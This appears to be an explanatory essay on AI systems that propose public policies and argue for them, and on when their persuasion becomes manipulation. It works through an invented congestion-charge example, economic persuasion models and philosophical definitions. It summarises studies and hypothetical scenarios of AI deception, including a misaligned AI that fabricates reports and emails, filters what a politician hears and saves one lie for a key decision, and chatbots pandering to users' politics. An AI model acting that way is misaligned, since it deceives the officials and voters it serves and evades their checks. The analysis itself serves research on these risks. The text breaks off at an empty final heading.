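# AI systems that argue for their own policy proposals and the risk of manipulation

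## What it means for an AI to propose a policy and argue for it

AI systems can help to design a public policy measure, such as a tax, a benefit rule or a traffic scheme, and can help to persuade people to adopt it. We call a system that does both a Proposer, whether it makes the arguments itself or writes them for officials and campaigners to use as their own. The worry is that a Proposer might manipulate people, which roughly means influencing them by bypassing their reasoning, or exploiting its weaknesses, instead of engaging it. Manipulation threatens autonomy, a person's capacity to form views and make choices for reasons they would endorse as their own. In politics it also threatens deliberation, the structured discussion in which people weigh reasons and opposing views before deciding. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation since at least the 1970s without agreeing, and the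 disagreement has carried over into AI research.

### Design and adoption

Suppose that a city wants less traffic in its centre and asks an AI to recommend a policy (the example and its figures are invented). The AI analyses traffic counts, incomes and bus routes, and recommends a congestion charge of $8 for any private car that enters the centre between 7 and 10 on a weekday morning. It forecasts 15 per cent less traffic inside the zone and 8 per cent more on the ring road, because some drivers will go that way to avoid the charge. The city then has the same AI brief the council and answer residents' questions.

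Economists call this design work mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an interaction, such as a tax or an auction, so that people's own choices lead to a desired result. With a road charge, for example, some drivers will pay, some will take the bus and some will leave home later. If the system has predicted their habits correctly, traffic will fall without anyone having to persuade drivers to change their plans.

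A charge that would cut traffic by 15 per cent has no effect unless the council votes for it, and the traffic model does not include the council. A better design may not win more votes. For example, a price that changed minute by minute with the traffic might manage traffic better but be harder to pass, because councillors could not explain it to voters. Councillors also care who pays and whether they can trust a forecast that they cannot rerun. If they object, whoever runs the system can change the design or try to change their minds, and changing their minds may well be easier. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes the general danger that rewarding effective influence creates an incentive to move from rational persuasion to methods that are more effective but harder to defend.

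A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers choice without forbidding anything or greatly changing costs. An AI can use one in the policy it proposes or in its argument for that policy. The policy could enrol every commuter in a discounted bus pass unless they opt out. The briefing could steer the council towards the charge by listing it first and printing its benefits in bold. A council might gladly vote to nudge commuters and still resent being nudged itself.

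### Who hears the argument, and by what route

The city's AI has three audiences. Officials in the transport department read its analysis and decide what goes to the council. Councillors, the legislators in this example, vote on those proposals. Residents ask questions, attend hearings and vote in council elections. These groups differ in how much they can check, since an official may be able to open the traffic model, while a resident asking a question late at night has only the AI's answer. Winning over a few people can also be enough. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that in a strongly hierarchical government, an AI need only influence the leaders, who then influence everyone under them.

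An AI system can most obviously argue for its policy in direct conversation, where, unlike in a leaflet, it can adjust to each reply. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, add that a long exchange allows persuasion in steps too small to notice. They also count AI-generated text as AI persuasion when a person passes it on word for word. So if a councillor pastes the system's paragraph into a speech, the AI is persuading her audience, who may not know it wrote the words.

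An AI's briefing paper can reach people who never talk to the AI, and much of its influence may come from the options it omits. If the paper compares only an $8 charge, a $15 charge and doing nothing, the council will not vote on a parking levy. The political scientist William Riker called such tactics heresthetic, or "structuring the world so you can win". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) illustrates the idea with a malingerer who fakes a suicide attempt. He fools a police officer, who takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules require her to admit him, so he has manoeuvred her without giving her a false belief. Councillors who know that parking levies exist but find only the charge on the agenda are in the same position. Some philosophers would not call this manipulation, since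 nothing has tampered with the councillors' minds, but the encyclopedia entry acknowledges that nobody has yet explained well how manoeuvring people in this way differs from manipulating them, or why the difference should matter morally.

### Three situations behind the same briefing

The same briefing could be produced in different situations. In the simplest, the mayor has already decided on the charge and tells the AI to persuade the council. The AI is then an advocate, like a lawyer or a press office, for a goal that a human chose. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use the common term "misuse" for cases in which people deliberately use such a tool to cause harm. Advocacy need not be misuse, and a council that knows it is reading the mayor's case can give its arguments less weight.

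Suppose instead that the mayor has no preference and asks for an even-handed comparison of the charge, a parking levy and more buses. The advice may still steer the council toward one of them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how training could cause this without anyone intending it. Developers often train language models on human approval of their answers, and if people approve of an authoritative tone even when the content is wrong, the model learns to use that tone. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, likewise allows that a model may omit context, leave uncertainty unstated or present evidence selectively without pursuing a goal. The adviser's slant may be milder than an advocate's, but the council has less reason to look for it.

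The remaining possibility is an AI with aims of its own. It might favour the charge because enforcement would give it control of a network of cameras, and leave that reason out of the briefing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a hypothetical system that first builds up trust and then only nudges a person who is choosing between two actions. Unlike the slanted adviser, such a system would slant its advice to serve its own aims, so the slant would probably persist across topics and adapt when people pushed back.

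Experiments do not always match these situations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants and public policy among its topics, tested a language model that had a covert goal under two sets of instructions. In one, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they did not tell it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The model had a side to argue in both conditions, so even the milder one tested an advocate rather than a neutral adviser.

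### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

Most of this literature defines persuasion as changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether by fair or unfair means. Some philosophers use the word only for fair means. The broad definition is more useful for studying AI because, as Jones and Bergen observe, a system instructed to change someone's opinion will probably use both fair and unfair means. Even the broad definition excludes coercion, because a coercer narrows a person's options until one remains and leaves their reasoning intact.

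Rational persuasion gives reasons and evidence that the listener can inspect and reject. El-Sayed and colleagues connect it with Jürgen Habermas's ideal of deliberation, in which "no force except that of the better argument" should matter. Under their definition, an AI's output is rational persuasion if it is likely to convince people by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Output is manipulative if it is likely to convince them by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Both definitions concern how the output is likely to work, so it can be manipulative even if it persuaded no one and no one intended it to manipulate.

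Other definitions emphasize concealment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a common definition of manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but warns that experts disagree on how to distinguish it from legitimate influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that manipulation "often" operates covertly, by obscuring intentions or exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in long conversations, treats concealing facts and concealing the objective that guides the conversation as forms of manipulation.

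At one extreme, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats any significant shift in opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation". Such shifts are easy to count, but this measure does not distinguish a councillor who changes her mind after reading a sound cost estimate from one who changes her mind because the system frightened her.

Philosophers mostly start from one of three ideas: that manipulation bypasses reason, that it tricks people into a faulty belief or emotion, or that it applies pressure short of coercion. Each idea fits some cases poorly. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs work on smokers' feelings and give them no new information, yet few people would call the pictures manipulative. A teenager nagging for a phone can be manipulative without tricking anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the view that manipulation has no set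 of necessary and sufficient conditions, and that cases only resemble clear examples of it more or less closely. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen defended this view in a 2025 book.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues sort the definitions that apply to AI by four features, and find trouble with every one.

A system has an incentive to change a person when doing so would raise its reward in training. One way to check for this is to draw a diagram with arrows running from the system's actions, through the things they affect, to its reward. If developers reward the city's AI whenever the council adopts a proposal, arrows run from the briefing to the councillors' beliefs, from those beliefs to the vote, and from the vote to the reward. The system therefore has an incentive to change the councillors' beliefs. It may never act on that incentive, because of poor training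 or lack of ability, and a system without the incentive could still manipulate people by accident. However, developers can alter the incentive.

Intent can distinguish manipulation from accidental influence. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that they are not making a claim about minds. They report one legal-style test, which requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. Applying this test to a language model requires knowing what the model predicts about the world, which is hard to determine. Klenk proposes avoiding this difficulty by defining manipulation as influence that aims to be effective, where the aim of revealing reasons to the listener does not explain the choice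 of method. Indifference to revealing reasons is enough, even without malice. Software that tries several versions of a web page and keeps the one that sells most could meet this definition even if nobody planned to trick anyone.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, because people who are aware of the influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Klenk disagrees and gives good examples of manipulation that people notice. House buyers may know exactly why the estate agent has been baking cookies, and customers struggling to cancel a subscription know that the company has made it tiresome on purpose. He adds that defining manipulation by concealment shifts the burden to the victims, by implying that they should have looked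 harder. Such a definition also has to specify what must be hidden. A resident may know that she is talking to an AI but not that the mayor has told it to argue for the charge, or she may know both but not that it has picked its examples to suit her.

Harm seems the most natural feature but may be the hardest to use. One test is whether the person would have been better off if the system had not acted, which requires guessing what they would have come to believe on their own. This is harder for a policy, because whether a resident is better off for having come to support the charge depends on whether the charge is a good idea, which is what the city is debating.

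### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that a way of influencing someone does to their autonomy or the integrity of their thinking, whatever the result. Outcome harm comes from what the person goes on to believe or do. On their account, manipulation always causes process harm and may also cause outcome harm. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm, since people can reason well from incomplete information.

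In the city, process harm and bad outcomes can easily occur separately. The AI might invent a survey to win the vote for a charge that then works well, which is process harm without a bad outcome. Or it might present all the evidence fairly, and the council might adopt a charge that ruins a street market nobody thought to include in the data.

Akbulut and colleagues counted how often the model used manipulative techniques, as a proxy for process harm, and measured how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed, as a proxy for outcome harm. The frequency of the techniques did not consistently predict the size of the change. Evaluators therefore cannot infer small effects from a low count of manipulative techniques, or manipulation from a large effect. The choice between measuring process harm and outcome harm matters in practice because some legal definitions apply only once a harmful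 outcome has occurred.

### Five sentences from the city's AI

The table applies three of the definitions to sentences the system might produce. The verdicts are judgements, and a reader could fairly dispute several.

| Sentence | Exploits a bias or misrepresents (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Hidden influence | Trickery |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We forecast 15 per cent less traffic in the centre and 8 per cent more on the ring road; the assumptions are attached." | No | No | No |
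| "Traffic in the centre will fall by 15 per cent." (to a resident of the ring road) | Probably, by cherry-picking | Yes, if she could not easily learn the other figure | Yes, if it leaves her with a false picture |
| "Nine in ten of your neighbours support the charge." (no survey exists) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Children with asthma live on your street, and you would vote against this?" (true, to a councillor) | Probably, through guilt | No | Only if the guilt is out of proportion |
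| "The draft motion sets the charge at $8; you can change the figure." | Possibly, through the pull of a default | Partly: the figure is visible, its pull less so | Only if $8 gets more weight than it deserves |

The invented survey fails all three tests, but it would not count as manipulation under a definition that requires intent if the model had produced the falsehood by accident, as language models do. The definitions disagree more about the asthma sentence. Nothing in it is hidden, so it is not manipulation under a definition based on covertness, but it probably is under one based on pressure. If voting against the charge really would be a serious wrong to those children, guilt may be the right response and the sentence may not be manipulative at all.

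The draft motion is a nudge. Its defenders can say that a motion has to contain some figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to this kind of defence with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview still may not bump a rival candidate out of the door. The $8 default looks innocent if the system chose it because its forecasts favour that figure, but less so if the system chose it because councillors tend to approve whatever the draft contains.

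Everything in the ring-road sentence is true, but a true statement can still mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about real recent crashes to keep you off a plane. *From Hallucination to Scheming* classes a true statement that misleads through selective emphasis as a form of deception. Jones and Bergen say there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation when facts are used selectively. Every short answer leaves something out, and an omission presumably matters when it bears on the listener's decision. The omitted 8 per cent is probably what matters most to a woman who lives beside the ring road. It matters much less to a resident of the centre, though she might still want to know for her neighbours' sake.

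Klenk's test, which has no column in the table, depends on why the system chose its words, so the words alone can't show whether any of these sentences is manipulative. This includes the candid forecast at the top. If training rewarded a system for getting its proposals adopted, the system might learn that admitting a drawback wins over sceptical councillors, and might disclose the ring-road figure only for that reason. The forecast would still count as rational persuasion under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, but it seems to count as manipulation under Klenk's.

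## Models and scenarios of an adviser that wants its proposal adopted

An AI that admits a drawback only because doing so wins votes is still telling the truth. In an economic model of this kind of persuasion, an adviser can be surprisingly successful even though it cannot lie and the listener reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the adviser wants. If nothing stops the same adviser from lying, it may be unable to persuade the listener at all, so an AI that wants its proposal adopted can benefit from a reputation for good advice.

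### Truthful reports that double the chance of adoption

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) starts with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the facts and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Here, the city's AI takes the prosecutor's place and the council takes the judge's. The AI wants the congestion charge adopted whether or not it is good for the city. Both initially believe there is a 0.3 chance that the charge is good. For the council, adopting a good charge is worth +1, adopting a bad one −1, and rejecting either 0. If the council puts the chance of a good charge at p, its expected payoff from adopting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it adopts when p is at least 0.5.

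Before the vote, the AI investigates the charge, choosing how to do so, but it must report the result truthfully. Without a report, the council still puts the probability that the charge is good at 0.3 and rejects it. If the investigation fully reveals whether the charge is good, the council adopts it exactly when it is good, which happens 30 per cent of the time.

The AI can do better with a cruder test. Suppose that it counts traffic only inside the zone. Every good charge passes this test, and so do those bad charges whose fault is that they push cars onto the ring road. Suppose also that these make up 3/7 of the bad charges. Out of ten charges like this one, three are good and seven are bad, so the test passes all three good ones and three of the bad ones. Half of the six that pass are good. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same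 answer:

P(good | pass) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A pass therefore raises the council's confidence in the charge just enough for it to adopt, and passes occur 60 per cent of the time. The AI has doubled its success rate without making a false statement, even though the council knew how the test worked and why the AI had picked it. The test can pass at most 3/7 of bad charges. If it passed more, the council's confidence after a pass would be below 0.5 and it would reject everything.

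Adopting the good charges gains the council 0.3 on average and adopting the bad ones loses it 0.3, so it is no better or worse off than it would have been with no advice. The table gives the totals for ten charges.

| What the council learns | Good charges adopted | Bad charges adopted | Council's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| The result of the AI's preferred test | 3 | 3 | 0 |
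| The result of the test the AI would pick if the council insisted on a chance of 0.75 | 3 | 1 | +2 |

In the last row, the council can bind itself in advance to a stricter standard, which would force the AI to choose a better test, one that passes only one bad charge in seven. But such a promise is hard to keep, because if a report put the chance that the charge is good at 0.6, the council would do better to adopt the charge than to stick to its rule.

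Bayes's rule requires only that the council's beliefs average out to the 0.3 it started with (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). Within that limit, the AI can choose a test that leaves the council certain the charge is bad when it rejects it and only barely persuaded when it adopts it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an adviser can gain in this way whenever the listener would not do what the adviser wants by default and a slight change of belief would not change the listener's choice. Most yes-or-no votes fit that description. If the council instead set the size of the charge in proportion to its confidence, and the AI simply wanted the highest charge on average, no choice of test would help the AI. This is a modest argument for letting councils adopt policies by degrees.

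The AI's report, like the candid traffic forecast, is probably rational persuasion under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition and manipulation under Klenk's. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the adviser as choosing information "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit".

### What holds the adviser to its word

All this depends on a strong assumption, which economists call commitment. In the 2009 version of *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow have the adviser commit both to disclose everything it learns and to limit what it learns. The city's AI has to publish the zone count even when the result counts against the charge. It also has to leave the ring road unstudied, or at least design its study in advance and stick to the design.

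Law can supply such a commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals supply another by requiring researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol patients. Kamenica and Gentzkow also mention contracts and reputation. They show that no other way of communicating would gain the adviser more, so 60 per cent is the maximum for an AI that faces a perfectly rational council, though it might do better against councillors who misjudge evidence.

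Without the commitment, the AI finds out whether the charge is good and can then tell the council anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. If the council believed the word "good", the AI would use it for every charge, good or bad. The council knows what the AI wants and can work this out, so the word gives it no information. Its estimate of the probability that the charge is good stays at 0.3, and it votes no. The AI's success rate falls from 60 per cent to zero. Even a good charge fails, because the AI has no way to show that it is telling the truth.

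An adviser whose aims only partly conflict with the listener's keeps some credibility. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that such an adviser will in effect report only a range that contains the truth. They also show that, under some further assumptions, the adviser can be more informative when its preferences are closer to the listener's.

Suppose, for example, that the best charge for the city is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10, that the AI knows the amount, and that it always wants a charge $1 higher. For both the AI and the council, the loss grows with the square of the miss, so large misses matter much more than small ones. If the council took exact figures on trust, the AI would add a dollar to every one. But the council can believe the AI when it says only whether the best charge is below or above $3. The council then sets the charge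 at the middle of that range, $1.50 or $6.50. When the best charge is exactly $3, the AI wants $4, which is equally far from both. It therefore prefers $1.50 when the best charge is lower than $3 and $6.50 when it is higher, so it has no reason to misreport. If the AI wanted $2.50 more than the city's best charge, the council could no longer believe even this rough message.

An AI that always wants a yes therefore has much to gain from being believed, and without a law to bind it, it has to earn that belief. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers the ground between full commitment and cheap talk. In that model, a report follows the announced procedure with some probability; otherwise the interested party dictates it, and the reader cannot tell which has happened. In the city example, suppose the AI breaks its announced rule with probability b and says "good" whenever it does. Then at least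 a share b of the bad charges get a "good" report, and the council will act on such reports only if that share is at most 3/7. So the AI needs the council to believe that it keeps to its rule at least 4/7 of the time, about 57 per cent. Below that threshold, it never wins approval. Above it, the AI can announce a looser rule, let through 3/7 of the bad charges in all, and win approval the full 60 per cent of the time. The council still gains nothing, however good the AI's reputation is.

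Protecting a record of good advice can give the AI a reason to report honestly. Suppose the council will permanently ignore the AI once it catches a false report. A lie wins at most one vote, while being ignored loses the AI an average of 0.6 of a vote on every later proposal. If the AI cares about its proposals equally and has two or more still to come, it loses more by lying than it gains. If one proposal matters more to it than all the others together, it has a reason to report honestly on the others and lie about that one. Lies are also harder to catch than this example assumes. A single failure doesn't show that the AI lied, because half of the charges the council adopts turn out badly even when the AI follows its announced rule.

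Requiring documents that the council can verify only partly solves the problem. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), an adviser gathers evidence in private and then chooses which results to disclose. The listener can verify those results but does not know how many tests the adviser could run. Under general conditions, the adviser does as well as it would if it could commit in advance to how it would test and report. This setup fits an AI that can run a traffic model a thousand times overnight and attach three genuine runs to its briefing.

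Real policies fit these models only loosely, since a charge is rarely just good or bad. The forum discussion *bayesian persuasion*, which an economist began by applying the model to persuasive AI, includes the concern that listing all the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. The 60 per cent figure is therefore not a forecast for any real council. It probably remains true that the adviser's choice of test affects votes and that credibility is most valuable to the adviser whose aims are furthest from the listener's.

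### An adviser that wants to please

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that has no policy to promote, unlike the AI in these other models, which wants a particular vote. It knows more than the person it advises about a fact that affects her, and it cares about both accuracy and her perceived welfare. The second aim gives it an incentive to tilt its advice towards what she would like to believe, which changes both the political content of its messages and how much she can learn from them. Training on users' approval could plausibly give an AI a similar concern for perceived welfare.

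A driver who dislikes the charge might ask the AI whether the charge will cut traffic. If she understands the AI's incentive, she can correct for the predictable part of its bias. She still learns less than she would from an accurate adviser, because the AI's answers depend less on the facts. If it gives her nearly the same soothing answer whether the charge would cut traffic by 5 per cent or by 25, she cannot tell which is true, even if she knows the answer is meant to soothe her. If she underestimates the incentive, she mistakes the AI's accommodation of her views for information, and her political preferences begin to shape her factual beliefs. Egorov and Sonin find that this produces polarization and radicalization.

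In their model, better-informed people also get more informative and less tilted advice, so an official who knows the traffic data might get a less slanted answer than a resident who does not. Greater sophistication can help people interpret advice but make the communication worse, perhaps because an AI has to tilt further to please someone who discounts its flattery. Contrary to the familiar worry about echo chambers, the distortion matters least when people already believe what they would like to be true. It matters most for people such as a driver who hopes the charge will fail but expects it to work.

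An AI like this can still affect which policies are adopted. If the mayor drafted the charge and hopes it is good, the AI may overstate its benefits to her. She may then present the overstated case to the council in good faith, so the councillors could be misled without anyone intending it.

*AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users, provides some evidence for the model's premise. It found that the systems tilted their answers towards users' politics. The tilt appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views, and the systems sometimes went as far as encouraging real-world action in line with those views.

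The evidence on polarization is less supportive. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that using a moderately sycophantic AI, one that tends to tell people what they want to hear, made their choices less polarized on average, although the sycophancy itself had the opposite effect. The paper suggests this happened because the AI also raised considerations that people leaning one way would have neglected. Consistent with this, AI use made people more accurate on objective tasks. Only 6 of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted this combination of effects. The result does not refute Egorov and Sonin, since an adviser's tilt can increase polarization while the information in the same answers reduces it by more. But it does mean that a tilted adviser will not necessarily leave its users polarized.

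DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT over three rounds about an economic policy misconception they held. A short warning that the system was biased against the participant's party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 per cent compared with a neutral message. Most of the effect remained, which puts these participants somewhere between Egorov and Sonin's two types. The reduction was not obviously an improvement, because ChatGPT was trying to correct a mistake, and a warning that makes people harder to mislead can also make them harder to inform.

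### The trusted adviser and its one false claim

The AI safety forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines a busy politician whose AI tries to make her believe, falsely, that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. A "misaligned" AI has aims its developers did not intend. The essay assumes that the AI is trying hard to spread particular falsehoods, either because it seeks power or because someone, such as a foreign state, tampered with its training to give it a secret loyalty. It also assumes that AI systems are far more capable than human staff and that there are no safeguards.

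The story starts well before the lie, when the AI warns the politician about an infrastructure bill and she dismisses the warning. Her state then spends $40 million on emergency repairs, and her approval rating collapses. The AI spends hours helping her recover, and she concludes that she should listen when it objects.

Later her AI tells her about the adviser in the same helpful tone it uses for everything else. Over the next month she receives other evidence. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work and has left much of his work to his own AI. A think tank report, which her AI has fabricated, contains graphs showing that his foreign policy advice has been consistently wrong. Constituents' emails, some real and some synthetic, demand action on the issue he told her to ignore. When she asks her AI for the case in his defence, it gives her the weakest arguments.

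She may agonise over the decision and still follow the adviser that has served her best. But according to the essay, it is more likely that she never stops to deliberate, because the AI has told her many surprising things that were true and nothing about this one prompts her to check it.

Two calculations with invented numbers show why the trick could work on a sensible person. Suppose the AI makes 200 claims in a year and one is false. If she checks ten at random, she has a 1 in 20 chance of checking the false one. Now suppose she starts with a 1 per cent suspicion that the adviser is disloyal, then hears six reports, each three times as likely if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. If the reports are independent, she should now be about 88 per cent sure that he is disloyal. If all six come from the same AI, as they do in the essay, they count as no more than one report, and she should be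 only about 3 per cent sure. If she doesn't know that they share a source, she can reason correctly from what she has heard and still be badly wrong.

The essay answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to happen. The essay responds that officials already use it widely. The second is that people are stubborn. The essay responds that the AI need not attack anything a politician holds dear. The AI can present its request as good for her constituents and her re-election, and she already has good reason to trust an adviser that is usually right. The third is that someone will expose the lie. The essay responds that the AI may filter what reaches the politician, and that people often keep false beliefs when others try to correct them, as tobacco executives did about smoking. A rival AI might expose the lie if it were in a position to do so and did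 not collude.

The first two replies show that the AI would have a chance to deceive her. The argument depends mostly on the third, because the lie fails if one source outside the AI's influence reaches her and she takes it seriously. The essay supports this reply with examples and analogies, and it concedes that she might sometimes change her mind. It also limits its claim to beliefs that are only slightly outlandish. It predicts that such an AI could turn a politician against a colleague, but could not convince her that 1 + 1 = 3.

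### Human advisers are biased too

A sceptic can point out that politicians have always depended on people who know more than they do. Treasury economists, road engineers and generals have pet projects and control the figures, yet they do not rule the politicians they advise. A minister can ask another department or an outside expert to check the numbers, and an adviser she catches lying may lose his job. She also tends to know what each of them favours, so she can discount a road engineer's advice to build a road.

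A politician can check an engineer's report against the treasury's criticism and an outside expert's review, and these checks work because the advisers are separate people. If one AI system drafts all three, the second opinion may have the same slant as the first. The politician may not know which way the AI is biased, since the bias may appear only on the rare question that matters to the AI. The AI is also harder to dismiss than an engineer because, the essay argues, politicians who distrust capable AIs will work more slowly than rivals who trust them.

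This reply depends more on how widely one system is used than on how clever it is. Much of the sceptic's point stands where departments use different systems, keep their own traffic counts and employ people who can read them. The essay itself advises governments to avoid large memory banks shared between copies of an AI, because they would help the copies coordinate. But the sceptic's point is weaker than it looks, because an adviser can influence decisions without having power over the people who make them. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, for example, doubles the number of convictions.

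### Earlier arguments about persuasive AI, and what can be tested

*Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum document from the time of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that draws heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, already described how people might come to trust a commercial AI product for its record. Its "assistant bot" gives users correct and relevant information about daily life, which they can check for themselves. They then come to rely on it for things they cannot check, expect it to know more than their friends do, and let it summarise the news for them. Even if nobody built it to persuade, training on simple customer feedback would tend to produce systems that reinforce people's existing beliefs.

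The document also describes a "companion bot", which influences someone's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would, and a more extreme system that wins people's trust even after they hear that it may be lying. It gives a 30 per cent chance that the assistant will become technically possible at least a year before AI could carry out long-term strategic plans. The chance is also 30 per cent for the companion and 15 per cent for the extreme system, though the document calls these "very made-up numbers".

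Its main argument for taking the risk seriously is that a human persuader has time to talk to only so many people, while an AI has no such limit. This matters because friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than advertisements do. Developers could also train an AI on a great many conversations. For $100 million, they could pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats and ask them to report their opinions after each one.

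The document gives several reasons to doubt that AI persuasion is a major threat. Humans evolved among other humans who tried to manipulate them, so easy ways to manipulate them should be rare. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have had very small effects, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. The views people report just after a conversation may not last or affect what they do. Overall, the document rates persuasion as perhaps a tenth as large a threat as the more standard scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals, though the two overlap.

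Several premises in these arguments can be tested experimentally. Based on the description of the assistant bot, researchers could give people an assistant for some months, let them check its answers on everyday matters, and then see whether they trust it over a friend on questions they cannot check. They could also plant a harmless error and record who notices, and use follow-up surveys to measure whether changes of opinion last. Egorov and Sonin propose a test for slanted advice that does not require varying the facts, such as the true effect of a congestion charge. The tester independently varies the user's stated preferences and prior beliefs, and can infer from the answers how much the AI responds to the facts. A government office could also trace the documents behind a decision to see how many depend on the same system.

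Other premises are much harder to test. Experiments on present systems cannot show whether future AIs with different goals would collude, or whether cautious politicians would lose out to trusting ones. A long record of accurate advice also cannot rule out that an AI is saving a false claim for one important decision, because an honest AI and one waiting to deceive would have the same record until then.

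## Arguments about autonomy, manipulation and democratic legitimacy

The politician in the forum essay loses a loyal adviser because of a lie, so the harm is easy to identify. It is harder to identify when the proposal is good. Suppose that the congestion charge would reduce air pollution and speed up the buses, and that residents support it because the AI told them, falsely, that nine in ten of their neighbours do. Arguments that something has still gone wrong are based on the residents' autonomy, on what a government could admit in public, or on what makes a vote binding.

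### Using people for a good purpose

The argument from autonomy runs as follows.

1. To manipulate people is to make them serve a plan by interfering with how they respond to reasons.
2. Making people serve a plan in this way treats them as instruments.
3. Treating people as instruments is wrong even when the plan benefits them.
4. So manipulating people into supporting a policy is wrong even when the policy is good.

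Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that covert online manipulation can cost people money but that its deeper harm is to autonomy. On this view, a resident who was manipulated into supporting a faster bus may have lost some autonomy, even though the bus saves her an hour a week and she suffers no economic harm.

In a 2025 paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit a person's reasoning rather than bypass it. The resident who hears that nine in ten of her neighbours like the charge sensibly concludes that it is probably all right, and the mayor uses that reasoning for the mayor's own purposes. Renzo applies the same argument to well-meant manipulation. Even if the mayor wants only what the resident wants for herself, the mayor is imposing that goal instead of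 leaving the resident free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation more simply, as a means of getting a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. In a 2025 book he argues that it works by inducing a mistake, such as a false belief or a choice against one's own better judgement, and that it is bad because mistakes are bad. This account explains what is wrong with the invented survey without referring to instruments, since the resident has a false belief even if she votes for the right policy. It may not explain why people who discover they were manipulated feel violated as well as mistaken.

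Sarah Buss, another philosopher, argues that the wrong of manipulation has little to do with autonomy, because manipulated people still choose and the manipulator depends on their choosing. She adds that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since people value courtship, which involves a good deal of it. But a resident who votes on a false belief is less able to get what she wants by voting, and it seems reasonable to count that as a loss of autonomy. People also enter courtship knowing roughly what to expect, whereas a resident who asks the city what a charge would cost her has not agreed to be charmed.

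Manipulation can increase autonomy. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers. In the city, the AI might exaggerate the benefits of free reading lessons for adults to get the budget through, and residents who then learned to read well could check more of what the city told them. Someone who accepts the autonomy argument can reply that the trick damaged autonomy briefly but served it overall, so it was regrettable but perhaps not wrong on balance. Giving this reply means abandoning the claim that manipulation is always forbidden, but few philosophers make that claim, because it would rule out manipulating a terrorist into revealing where he has hidden a bomb. There is still a presumption against manipulation, so an AI should argue honestly wherever honest argument would be enough.

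Sophie Gibert thinks that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. If she is right, the question is whether residents have a right to a truthful account from their own government. They plausibly do, and they may not have the same right against a shop or a friend, so an AI that speaks for the city may have to meet a stricter standard than one that sells shoes.

The autonomy argument also depends on someone having a plan. If the mayor orders the AI to win the vote, residents become instruments of her plan. An adviser that acquired its slant by accident in training may have no plan. One could blame the developers for taking too little care over how their system influences people, but carelessness is different from using someone. The argument therefore fits the AI advocate better than the accidentally slanted adviser, even if both leave residents with the same opinions.

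### The autonomy paradox

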